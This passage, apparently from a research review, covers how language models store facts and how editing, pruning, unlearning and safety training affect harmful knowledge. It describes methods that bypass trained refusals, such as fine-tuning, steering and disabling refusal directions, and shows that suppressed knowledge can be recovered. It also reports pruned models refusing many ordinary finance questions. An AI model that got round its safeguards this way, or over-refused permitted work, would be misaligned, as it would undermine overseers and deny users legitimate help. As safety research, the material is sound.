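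Hase and colleagues' edits had an average score above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, including layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer could then override what other layers contribute. Suppose, to simplify, that layers 12 to 16 together add 5 units in favour of "Seattle". An edit to layer 6 that adds 20 units in favour of "Paris" will prevail, even though the weights in layers 12 to 16 haven't changed. If edits work this way, a successful one may suppress the old association without removing it from the weights.

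They also tried erasing facts by editing the weights to make the correct answer less likely. Tracing was hardly more useful for this. Across all their editing methods and goals, it explained at most another 3.2 percentage points of the variation. They tested only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, since it finds where the activations carry information about a fact during a run, and this need not be where editing the weights works best.

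In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection. The thesis is that feed-forward weights store facts, and its strongest version is that two to five neurons, or key-value pairs, hold a given fact. Using the same search method, they located grammatical number in two neurons of BERT, an older language model. Switching off the plural neuron made words such as "these" and "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which is not a plural word but often appears before plural nouns. The model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence flipped in at most 5.2% of cases. They concluded that the neurons encoded which words tend to occur together and that the rest of the model still determined the outcome.

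ROME changes answers much more reliably, but the changes are narrow. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, it still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada's federalist system of government. Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which about 90% of edits carried over to a paraphrase, but only about 50% to a consequence of the fact. For instance, if someone's university changes from Trinity College to Harvard, the city where they studied should change from Dublin to Boston.

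Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward weights store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. That may be right if knowledge requires consistent beliefs, but it is less reassuring for misuse, where a single wording that still elicits the information can be enough. An edit that changes the model's answer about "toothache" but not about "tooth pain" is therefore a poor way to delete a fact. The editing results do show that the weights causally affect the model's answers, since editing only the weights changes the city the model outputs for the same question.

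Recent work still uses the memory picture but has not settled where facts are stored. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses feed-forward parts as keys and values, and compares them with sparse autoencoders, which researchers train separately to split activations into readable features. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results on Google's Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10, but it also compares how well editing works in eight candidate ranges of layers, a sensible precaution given Hase and colleagues' findings. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early feed-forward parts matter most in GPT-type models, while factual associations in Alibaba's Qwen family are concentrated more in attention. Knowing where one model stores facts may therefore be of little use for another.

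Safety training seems to change little about where a model stores facts. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Du and colleagues that models store facts in much the same places before and after post-training, whereas the activation patterns linked to refusal change substantially. The content stored in those places could still differ, but the finding fits the evidence that trained refusals hide knowledge without removing it.

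### Why a fact is spread out

Every training update adjusts all the weights, and the same weights are used for millions of other predictions. As a result, each fact depends on many weights and shares them with many other facts, as in the memory with two weights. This makes it hard to remove one fact cleanly, and a pruning study by Orgad and colleagues likewise found that factual knowledge was not separable.

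The training text also repeats a fact in different forms. A sentence that begins with Canada and ends with Ottawa trains the model to predict "Ottawa" from "Canada", and a sentence in the opposite order trains the reverse prediction. The model can learn one association without the other, which would explain why an edit to the first leaves the second in place. Several layers can contribute to the same answer, and both attention and feed-forward weights can hold the link. These are redundant routes to a fact more than identical copies of it, so disabling one doesn't disable the rest.

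### How much the weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage without looking for locations at all. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and turned these into short biographies. Because the attributes were random, a model could not work them out from general knowledge, and Allen-Zhu and Li knew how much information the text contained. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, plus a choice of two pronouns, so one person's details, apart from the name, come to

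log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 48 bits

or 6 bytes. They trained models on nothing but these biographies and calculated from each model's accuracy the smallest number of bits it must have stored. The result was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes, provided that each fact came up about 1,000 times in training. At 100 times, it was about 1 bit. Models with no feed-forward parts at all came close to the same 2 bits, so the feed-forward parts can't be essential for storing facts, even if ordinary models rely on them heavily.

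Rounding each weight to 8 bits did not reduce the capacity, so stored facts tolerate small errors in every weight. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, models that saw the useful material 100 times stored only about a twentieth as much of it as they did without the junk. Ordinary web text is much messier than these biographies, so 2 bits per parameter is better treated as a ceiling under good conditions than as an estimate for a commercial model.

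The estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter comes from Morris and colleagues (2025). According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), they studied GPT-style models and separated unintended memorisation (what a model retains about its particular training data) from generalisation (the patterns that also help it predict other text). They found that models memorise until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise. The two estimates are compatible because Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model can use, such as to answer a question about a birthday, whereas Morris and colleagues counted memorised data of any kind.

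For a model with 8 billion parameters, the higher figure gives

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

and the lower one gives 2 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, the file itself takes up 16 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that even a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. A less optimistic estimate, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites, is that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters if the model saw each fact 100 times.

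Neither limit would keep out much dangerous knowledge. Storing the correct choices for all 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions takes at most 2 bits each, or about 320 bytes in total, less than a ten-millionth of 3.6 gigabytes. Explanations of the answers would take far more space, but still a tiny share of the 3.6 gigabytes. Whether a model learns a subject probably depends much more on how often the subject appears in the training text than on whether the model has room for it.

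### Rebuilding a deleted fact

Even perfectly deleting one fact might not be enough, because a model can sometimes deduce it from others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter novels. A model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still be able to deduce it from knowing that Arthur Weasley is the father of both, or that Molly is their mother. To prevent this, a developer has to block every such deduction.

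Their method first searches for the paths. It asks the model about the people and things connected with the target fact, and also reads candidate names from the model's activations, since its answers mention only part of what it has stored. On Gemma4-31B-Base, this second source raised the number of valid paths from 828 to 1,376. A separate language model then checks that each path really supports the target. Finally, the method chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks all the paths, on the assumption that facts the model is more confident about are more costly to lose. Suppose its confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.70 that he is Ginny's, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.80 that she is Ginny's. The cheapest cut removes the two facts about Ginny, at a cost of 1.50, where removing all four would cost 3.35. (The shared surname would still be a strong hint.)

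Wang and colleagues tested this on the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, about 30 per fact. The table shows their results for one unlearning method, gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on chosen facts. In the third column, a score of 1 means every path is broken, and 0 means the paths are, on average, as strong as before.

| Model | Facts chosen for unlearning | Weakening of supporting paths | Nearby answers that stay the same | Reasoning test |
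|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.799 | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 70.7% | 87.4% |
| | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.926 | 74.5% | 88.6% |
| Gemma4-31B-Base | Targets only | 0.552 | 88.8% | 74.0% |
| | Targets and all supporting facts | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| | Targets and cheapest cut | 0.690 | 90.5% | 69.8% |

The Gemma model with the perfect score no longer gave any of its earlier answers to nearby questions and scored zero on the reasoning test, although its score on a separate test of general knowledge fell only from 76.0% to 73.8%. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left many paths usable. On Qwen, unlearning the targets alone considerably weakened the paths, probably because gradient ascent also damages neighbouring facts. A gentler form of training that adjusts few parameters, by contrast, produced negative scores with some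 unlearning methods, meaning that the supporting facts had become stronger on average.

These scores probably make forgetting look more complete than it is. They are averages over paths, and a deduction needs only one path. A fact with 32 paths, 31 of them broken and one fully intact, would score 0.97. The method's average score also fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues measured whether the supporting facts survived but did not test whether the unlearned models could carry out the deductions. A model may have both premises and still fail to combine them.

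Dangerous knowledge is likely to be harder to remove than facts about family trees. A model could work out a hazardous step in virology from premises that include much of what a medical student learns, so removing enough of them to block every deduction could also remove a good deal of legitimate biology. If the premises stay, protection depends on neither the model nor its user making the deduction.

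The first premise of the argument therefore holds in a physical sense. Facts leave traces in the weights, and changing the weights can change what the model says about those facts. To confirm that a fact has been removed, a developer has to test whether anyone can still recover it by rewording the prompt, training the model further or deducing it. Checking that one place in the network is empty is not enough, because facts are not stored as separate files.

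## Recognising harm, knowing harmful facts and producing harmful answers

People use "harmful knowledge" to mean at least four things: recognising that a request is harmful, holding the facts that would answer it (the main sense so far), being able to turn those facts into a usable answer, and being disposed to give that answer to whoever asks. A change to the weights can affect one of these without affecting the others, so a model may have "lost" its harmful knowledge in one sense but not in another.

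### Four meanings of harmful knowledge

Suppose a stranger asks a hospital pharmacist how to poison someone without getting caught. She recognises what the question is for. She knows the toxicology because she helps to treat overdoses, and she could write a clear answer, but she doesn't want to. A colleague who has forgotten most of his toxicology would recognise the purpose just as quickly but couldn't give a useful answer. A toxicology textbook contains the facts but can't recognise what a question is for.

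Researchers test language models for each of these separately:

| | What it means | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones | Ask it whether each of a mixed set of requests could cause harm |
| Facts | The weights hold usable information about the subject | Multiple-choice questions such as WMDP-Bio |
| Production | The model can compose a specific, usable answer | Score its answers when refusals don't get in the way |
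| Disposition | The model gives such answers when people ask | Count how often it complies |

Recognising harm overlaps with knowing harmful facts. To warn someone against mixing bleach with ammonia, a model needs the fact that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas, and a malicious person could use the same fact.

Most such facts are dual-use. An emergency doctor, for example, has to know how a nerve poison stops a patient breathing. The fact becomes dangerous when combined with a harmful aim, suitable materials, practical skill and usually many other facts. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, describe the WMDP questions as benign and note that models rarely refuse them. They also generated a list of questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, one of which asks for the best antidote to strychnine. Hospital manuals explain how to treat strychnine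 poisoning, but an automatic classifier gave this question a harm score of 0.68 out of 1, presumably because the question also mentions avoiding detection.

A harmless request can also sound harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How to kill the lights in my room?" A developer therefore can't sort facts into harmful and harmless by looking at each one alone. In practice, the developer has to draw the line by subject, level of detail and combination of facts, and almost any line will class some useful biology as harmful.

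### Knowing that and knowing how

Philosophers have long distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A person can know all the rules of chess and play badly, and a good cyclist may be unable to explain how she keeps her balance. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how does not reduce to knowing truths. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly. If acting intelligently always required first considering a truth about how to act, then considering that truth intelligently would require first considering another, and so on without end.

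Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a special kind of knowing that. In their view, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some particular way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride, and grasps this in the practical way that riding involves. They also distinguished knowing how from ability, since a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play the piano.

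Research on amnesia gave the distinction some experimental support. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire (1980) taught amnesic patients to read mirror-reversed words. The patients improved as quickly as people with normal memory and kept the skill for at least three months, although they remembered the words they had read poorly. This shows that brain damage can impair one kind of memory while sparing another. It doesn't settle the philosophical dispute, because Stanley and Williamson could reply that the patients had learned a truth about how to read such words without being able to state it.

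Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, cite all three works and similarly ask whether a language model writes malware with the same weights it uses to explain why malware is dangerous. They deliberately damaged models and studied the effects, much as neurologists study the effects of brain injuries.

The analogy fits some subjects better than others. Writing a working malicious program exercises the dangerous skill itself, but writing a laboratory protocol shows skill at writing, and the reader still has to know how to carry the protocol out. "Production" here means the ability to compose an answer, which may take far less skill than doing what the answer describes.

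### Recognising harm and refusing

A chatbot may refuse a request without having recognised it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues tested whether refusal and recognition of harm go together inside three open-weight chat models: Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B.

Chat software places a few fixed tokens after each message to mark the end of the user's turn. Earlier studies of refusal looked at the activations on the last of these closing tokens. Zhao and colleagues also examined the last token of the message itself. Both positions are at or after the end of the request, so the activations at either can carry information about all of it.

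At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that a model refused, and separately for harmless requests that it accepted. These averages alone cannot separate harmfulness from refusal, because in both groups the two go together. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, in which it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. For each mistake, Zhao and colleagues computed

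s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂)

where h is the list of activations, μ₁ is the average for refused harmful requests and μ₂ the average for accepted harmless ones. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive s means that the mistake resembles the refused harmful requests more closely. On average, the mistakes fell into opposite groups at the two positions:

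| The model's mistake | At the end of the message | At the end of the closing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| It answered a harmful request | Resembles harmful requests | Resembles accepted requests |
| It refused a harmless request | Resembles harmless requests | Resembles refused requests |

Activations at the end of the message therefore mostly tracked harmfulness, while those at the end of the closing tokens mostly tracked refusal. For example, when Llama2 refused harmless requests, its activations at the end of the message still indicated that the requests were harmless.

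Such a correlation does not show that the model uses the information. Zhao and colleagues therefore subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones to get a "harmfulness direction", and constructed a "refusal direction" from refused and accepted requests. Adding either direction to the activations is a form of steering, which changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. When they steered Llama3 on harmless requests, it refused up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. In Llama2 the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

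Steering along either direction made the models refuse, so refusals alone could not show whether the two directions meant different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the models to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When the request was harmless, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When the request was harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

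This is good evidence that the models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, because changing the harmfulness direction altered their judgment of harm, while changing the refusal direction mostly did not. It is weaker evidence that the models judge harm accurately. Zhao and colleagues tested the harmfulness score as a detector on harmful requests that each model had answered. It detected 93.9% of them in Llama2, 59.3% in Llama3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. For the two newer models, either the score missed part of what the model represented or the model often had not recognised the harm.

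They also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer harmful requests that were not among the examples, but their harmfulness scores for these requests barely changed. A model can evidently still recognise harm after it has stopped refusing, so a developer who finds this recognition in the activations learns little about what the model will do.

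### Disabling harmful answers

People can get round trained refusals by changing the request, the model's output or the weights. Orgad and colleagues investigated what happens next, by looking for the weights that a model needs to compose the harmful answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. They gave every weight W an importance score:

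I(W) = W · ∂L/∂W

Here L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful response, and ∂L/∂W measures how L changes when the weight W grows slightly. Setting the weight to zero changes L by roughly −I. For example, if W is 0.5 and ∂L/∂W is −0.2, the score I is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero would raise L by about 0.1 and make the response about 10% less probable. A weight with a strongly negative score helps to produce the response, while one with a positive score makes it less likely.

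Orgad and colleagues collected responses to 412 harmful requests from copies of the models that no longer refused, and averaged each weight's scores over those responses. They scored the weights again on 412 ordinary requests, this time ignoring the sign, to find the weights that mattered for harmless tasks. They then pruned, or set to zero, the weights that ranked near the top for harmful responses but not for ordinary ones. These weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

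The table shows how this affected two of the models. Apart from the trivia scores, the figures come from tests that bypassed refusals, so they reflect the models' capabilities more than their tendency to refuse.

| | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests recognised as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
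| Harmless requests recognised as harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |

The harmfulness score measures both willingness and useful detail, so an answer that neither refuses nor helps scores low. Many of the pruned models' answers did neither. When the researchers had also disabled refusal, the models often repeated a letter or a phrase instead of giving instructions. Pruning the same number of random weights, of similar size and from the same parts of the network, had essentially no effect. Pruning the next-highest-scoring weights reduced harmful answers less than pruning the top ones.

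The pruned models mostly kept their ability to recognise harm and explain it. However, the pruned Llama wrongly flagged 32% of harmless requests, up from 2%. Both pruned models also refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, and gave explanations only when the researchers bypassed these refusals. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%, while the Qwen models usually apologised and then answered.

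Pruning also did not eliminate harmful answers entirely. On a separate set of requests that combined two methods of bypassing refusals, the pruned Llama scored 0.35, down from 0.67 before pruning. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. In five further kinds of test, the reduction ranged from about 32% to more than 99%, depending on the model and the test.

*Different harms share weights.* To test whether each kind of harm depends on separate weights, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights selected using requests from one category and tested the model on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning on malware requests alone also made models much worse at producing hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other but barely overlapped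 with the weights for answering trivia. Writing malware and writing hate speech require very different information, so this result would be surprising if the shared weights stored harmful facts. They may instead be part of the process of complying with a request that the model has learned to treat as forbidden.

*Refusal depends on different weights from harmful production.* Pruning weights that support refusal made the models answer more harmful requests, but it also damaged their explanations. After one version of this pruning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model explained that a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" was ambiguous and might refer to games about pirates. Pruning the refusal weights in only five to seven consecutive layers worked about as well as pruning them throughout the model, whereas harmful production depended on weights spread over many more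 layers. In both Qwen models, pruning those weights in a block of half the layers or fewer never had the full effect of pruning them throughout the model.

After fine-tuning on only 30 harmful examples, the pruned models could again produce much of the harmful content. Thirty examples could hardly have taught them the answers to all the test requests, so much of the information must still have been in the weights. The recovery was incomplete, however. A separate language model rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how useful they would be to a malicious person. After the same fine-tuning, the unpruned models' answers had a median score of 9, while the pruned models' answers received more scores between 1 and 4. Some of the pruned models' answers had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but no usable content. Pruning might have destroyed some of the information, or 30 examples might have been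 too few to rebuild the skill of using it, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

*Facts were harder to separate.* As a control, Orgad and colleagues used the same method to look for weights that support factual knowledge. They scored how important each weight was for answering 1,000 trivia questions, then pruned the highest-scoring weights. The models lost trivia knowledge and the ability to produce harmful answers at roughly proportional rates. This suggests that facts depend on weights the model also uses for much else, which fits the evidence that facts are spread across many weights. But trivia covers many subjects, and knowledge of a narrow field such as virology might be easier to isolate. Orgad and colleagues say only that some capabilities separate cleanly under their method and that factual recall did not.

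These results complicate the argument's second conclusion, that only changing the weights can remove a harmful capability. Pruning changes the weights, and it can greatly weaken a model's ability to produce harmful answers while leaving most of its knowledge intact, whereas unlearning aims to remove the knowledge. Because most of the knowledge remains after pruning, someone who can retrain the model might be able to restore that ability.

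### What safety training does to the weights

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, gave an early statement of the view that safety training adds only a thin layer, or "wrapper", over intact abilities. They found that a capability fine-tuning seemed to have changed came back after only a few steps of further training on a related task. They warned that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper while fine-tuning a model for something else. But their tasks were synthetic, so the results might not have applied to ordinary language.

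Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a more realistic case, the effect of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on toxic language. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. According to Atil and colleagues' summary, this training left the feed-forward weights that promote toxic text largely intact. Small changes across the model added up to a shift in the activations that bypassed those weights, so the model produced less toxic text.

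In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison for ordinary facts, between base models from the Llama and Mistral families and their post-trained versions. Using a variant of causal tracing, they copied one internal list of numbers from a run on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a run on a false one, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and measured how far the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the fact affected the verdict.

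For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps before and after full post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, including one drawn from text used in post-training. Lists copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, so the old representations were still usable. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training had also created new representations.

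Du and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and post-training changed it little. A classifier built from the base model's activations was right about 95.9% of the post-trained model's statements on cities, compared with 94.7% for one built from the post-trained model's own activations. The refusal direction changed more. Adding the post-trained Llama's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%.

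However, Du and colleagues tested only short, simple statements about topics such as cities and the sizes of numbers. The maps could also be similar despite small changes in content, particularly because the procedure set the lower half of the values to zero. The study did not test whether post-training affects the ability to assemble many facts into a long set of instructions.

Orgad and colleagues provide evidence that safety training changes how the weights support harmful answers. They measured how far pruning could reduce harmful answers while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. The reduction was 47.5% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 92.2% for the version with safety training. Safety training had apparently made harmful answers depend on weights that the model needed less for other things.

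They could follow this process in OLMo-3-7B because its developers published versions from successive stages of training. The table gives the largest reduction from pruning that lowers trivia accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The last column matters more, because a model that can still refuse may score well just by refusing more often.

| Stage just completed | Reduction if the model can still refuse | Reduction with refusal disabled |
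|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | Not measured |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, pruning mainly strengthened refusals. From the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage on, pruning made models less able to produce harmful answers, even when they could not refuse. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, pruning reduced harmful answers by only 39.7% with refusal disabled.

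The evidence that safety training caused the change is only suggestive, because nobody trained two otherwise identical models with and without it, and later stages of training differ in more than their safety data. In the base Qwen models, harmful production was already about as separable from general ability as in the safety-trained ones. Orgad and colleagues noticed, though, that the base models also refused some requests, perhaps because their pretraining text included examples of refusals. Size also matters, since they could not separate harmful production from general ability in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but could do so easily in those with 14 and 32 billion.

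These findings are compatible with the "thin layer" view if that view is about what a model can still do. With refusals bypassed but no pruning, the safety-trained Llama had a harmfulness score of 0.58, not far below the base model's 0.66. When the researchers disabled refusal as well, its score was 0.79. The effects of safety training were superficial in that the model could still produce harmful answers, but the training had also changed the weights in a way that made this ability easier for a developer to prune.

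### Measuring the safety gap

If refusals leave the underlying knowledge in place, a developer needs to estimate what a model could do without them. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate this by multiplying two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right. Compliance is the share of dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is the result without safeguards minus the result with them.

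Take an invented model that answers 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. With its safeguards it complies with 5% of dangerous requests, and without them it complies with 95%:

with safeguards: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035

without safeguards: 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665

The gap is 0.63. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, and the whole difference comes from its disposition to answer.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the probabilities the model gave the letters A, B, C and D, so a refusal could not hide the answer. They tested compliance with biological requests using 283 open-ended questions that a language model had written and a safety classifier had marked as harmful. A second automatic grader decided whether the model had complied. They removed the safeguards from five Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and from five smaller Qwen-2.5 models.

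Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. However, the original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while models without safeguards answered up to 95%. With safeguards, effective dangerous capability stayed below 0.05 for most models regardless of size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was an exception because it complied much more often even with its safeguards in place. Without safeguards, effective dangerous capability increased with size, so the gap between the original and modified models widened. The Qwen models showed the same pattern.

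The measure treats guessing as knowledge, which makes small models look more capable than they are. A model that knew no biology could score 25% by chance, and with 95% compliance its effective dangerous capability would be about 0.24. Atil and colleagues correct for this in a score of their own, which subtracts the chance level and rescales the rest:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

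This correction changes the smallest Llama model's score from 55% to 0.40 and the largest model's from 85% to 0.80. The largest model's score is then twice the smallest's, compared with about 1.5 times before the correction. The correction does not deal with other test-taking tricks, such as choosing the longest answer.

Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on WMDP's benign questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure overestimates the danger if models are worse at dangerous requests. They do not directly measure the quality of the harmful answers models produce, so a model could do well on the multiple-choice questions and comply readily, yet give poor instructions. They checked answers to harmless trivia questions and found that fine-tuning away the safeguards typically made the answers 10 to 30 percentage points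 worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Another way of removing the safeguards left the quality of answers almost unchanged.

Their results come from two model families with fairly ordinary safety training, so the gap may be different in newer models with stronger protection. The method still shows the problem with testing only the version that a developer plans to release. As the models grew, they became more knowledgeable but also better at refusing, so tests with the safeguards in place showed almost no increase in danger. That low figure may be about right for a customer of a well-guarded service, but not for someone who has the weights.

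## Removing knowledge from a trained model, and testing whether it is gone

A developer who does not want to rely on refusals can try to remove harmful knowledge from a trained model through unlearning. After unlearning, the model usually does badly on questions about the subject, either because the weights no longer hold the information or because they still hold it but the model does not output it. Researchers have built several tests to distinguish these cases, and most of the unlearned models they tested still held much of the knowledge that seemed to be gone.

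### Three levels of forgetting

We can define suppression and removal exactly using usable information, the measure I_R from earlier. Let W′ be the weights after unlearning, Y the correct answer to a question, and R the set of procedures available to the strongest attacker a developer can realistically expect.

suppression: p(Y | ordinary prompts; W′) is low, but I_R(W′ → Y) > 0

removal: I_R(W′ → Y) = 0

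Knowledge has been removed from a model if nothing an attacker does to the weights lets them get answers better than guessing. Zero mutual information between the weights and that knowledge would be a stricter condition.

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, sort the results of unlearning into three levels:

| Level | What unlearning has achieved | Which attackers it stops |
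|---|---|---|
| Behavioural suppression | The model no longer gives the unwanted answers to ordinary prompts | Unsophisticated users who can only type prompts |
| Representation-level attenuation | The activations carry less of the knowledge, but some remains | None completely, though recovery costs more for people who know how the model works |
| True forgetting | The model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the unwanted data | All, including people who have the weights |

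Researchers who reviewed methods for removing knowledge from a trained model concluded that none of them achieves true forgetting. Most gradient-based methods, the usual kind, achieve only behavioural suppression.

True forgetting and removal are not quite the same. If A is the training process, D the full training data and D_f the part to forget, true forgetting requires an unlearning process U that satisfies

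Pr[U(A(D)) = W] = Pr[A(D without D_f) = W]

for every possible set of weights W. Setting every weight to zero would remove all knowledge from a model, but it would not satisfy this condition, because a retrained model still works. In the other direction, a model retrained without one virology paper may learn the same facts from a textbook that stayed in the data. It would count as having truly forgotten the paper while still holding the facts. For dangerous knowledge, then, the guarantee is only as good as the choice of what to leave out.

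### How the main methods work

*Gradient ascent* runs training backwards. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the next token of a text more probable, while gradient ascent makes it less probable. Used alone, this quickly ruins a model, so developers add a retain term, which is ordinary training on text the model should still handle well:

loss = L_retain − λ · L_forget

The number λ sets how hard the developer pushes towards forgetting. Deeb and Roger call this combination gradient difference.

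The difficulty is that L_forget has no upper limit. It is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it rises from 0.7 at a probability of one half to 4.6 at 1% and 13.8 at one in a million, and the training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer. A variant called negative preference optimisation (NPO) compares the current probability p with the original p₀ and uses

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

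With β = 1, the loss falls from 1.39 at the start to 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely, so making the answer even less likely barely reduces the loss. But lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. Shankar and colleagues describe a "squeezing effect", in which much of the probability goes to paraphrases of the same answer. The model then stops producing the exact sentence but may still convey its content.

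For both versions, any change to the weights that lowers the probability of certain words is enough, and neither retraces the steps by which the model learned the fact. Changing the last few layers can lower that probability while leaving the earlier layers as they were.

*RMU*, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, works on activations instead of answers. The developer picks a layer and trains the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless activations there, while harmless text produces the same activations as before:

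loss = ‖h(hazardous text; W) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(harmless text; W) − h(harmless text; W₀)‖²

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, W₀ the original weights, u a random direction and c a fixed length. On a virology question, the later layers receive something close to noise, and the model does little better than guessing. Li and colleagues reported that RMU lowered WMDP scores substantially and mostly preserved general ability.

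*Circuit breaking* also retrains activations, but it has no fixed target. It penalises any resemblance between the new activations and those the original model would have had while producing a harmful answer:

loss = max(0, cos(h(harmful text; W), h(harmful text; W₀))) + a retain term like RMU's

The penalty falls to zero once the two lists are at right angles. If the model then starts on a harmful answer, its activations differ from what they were before, and the text tends to become incoherent. The method aims to interrupt harmful answers, and its loss does not require removing the underlying facts as long as the activations that lead to them have changed.

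### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger devised a test that separates hidden information from missing information. It takes a set of facts that the model knows and that have nothing to do with one another, and proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the facts at random into two groups, T (for training) and V (for validation).
2. Apply the unlearning method to both.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on T.
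4. Measure its accuracy on V.

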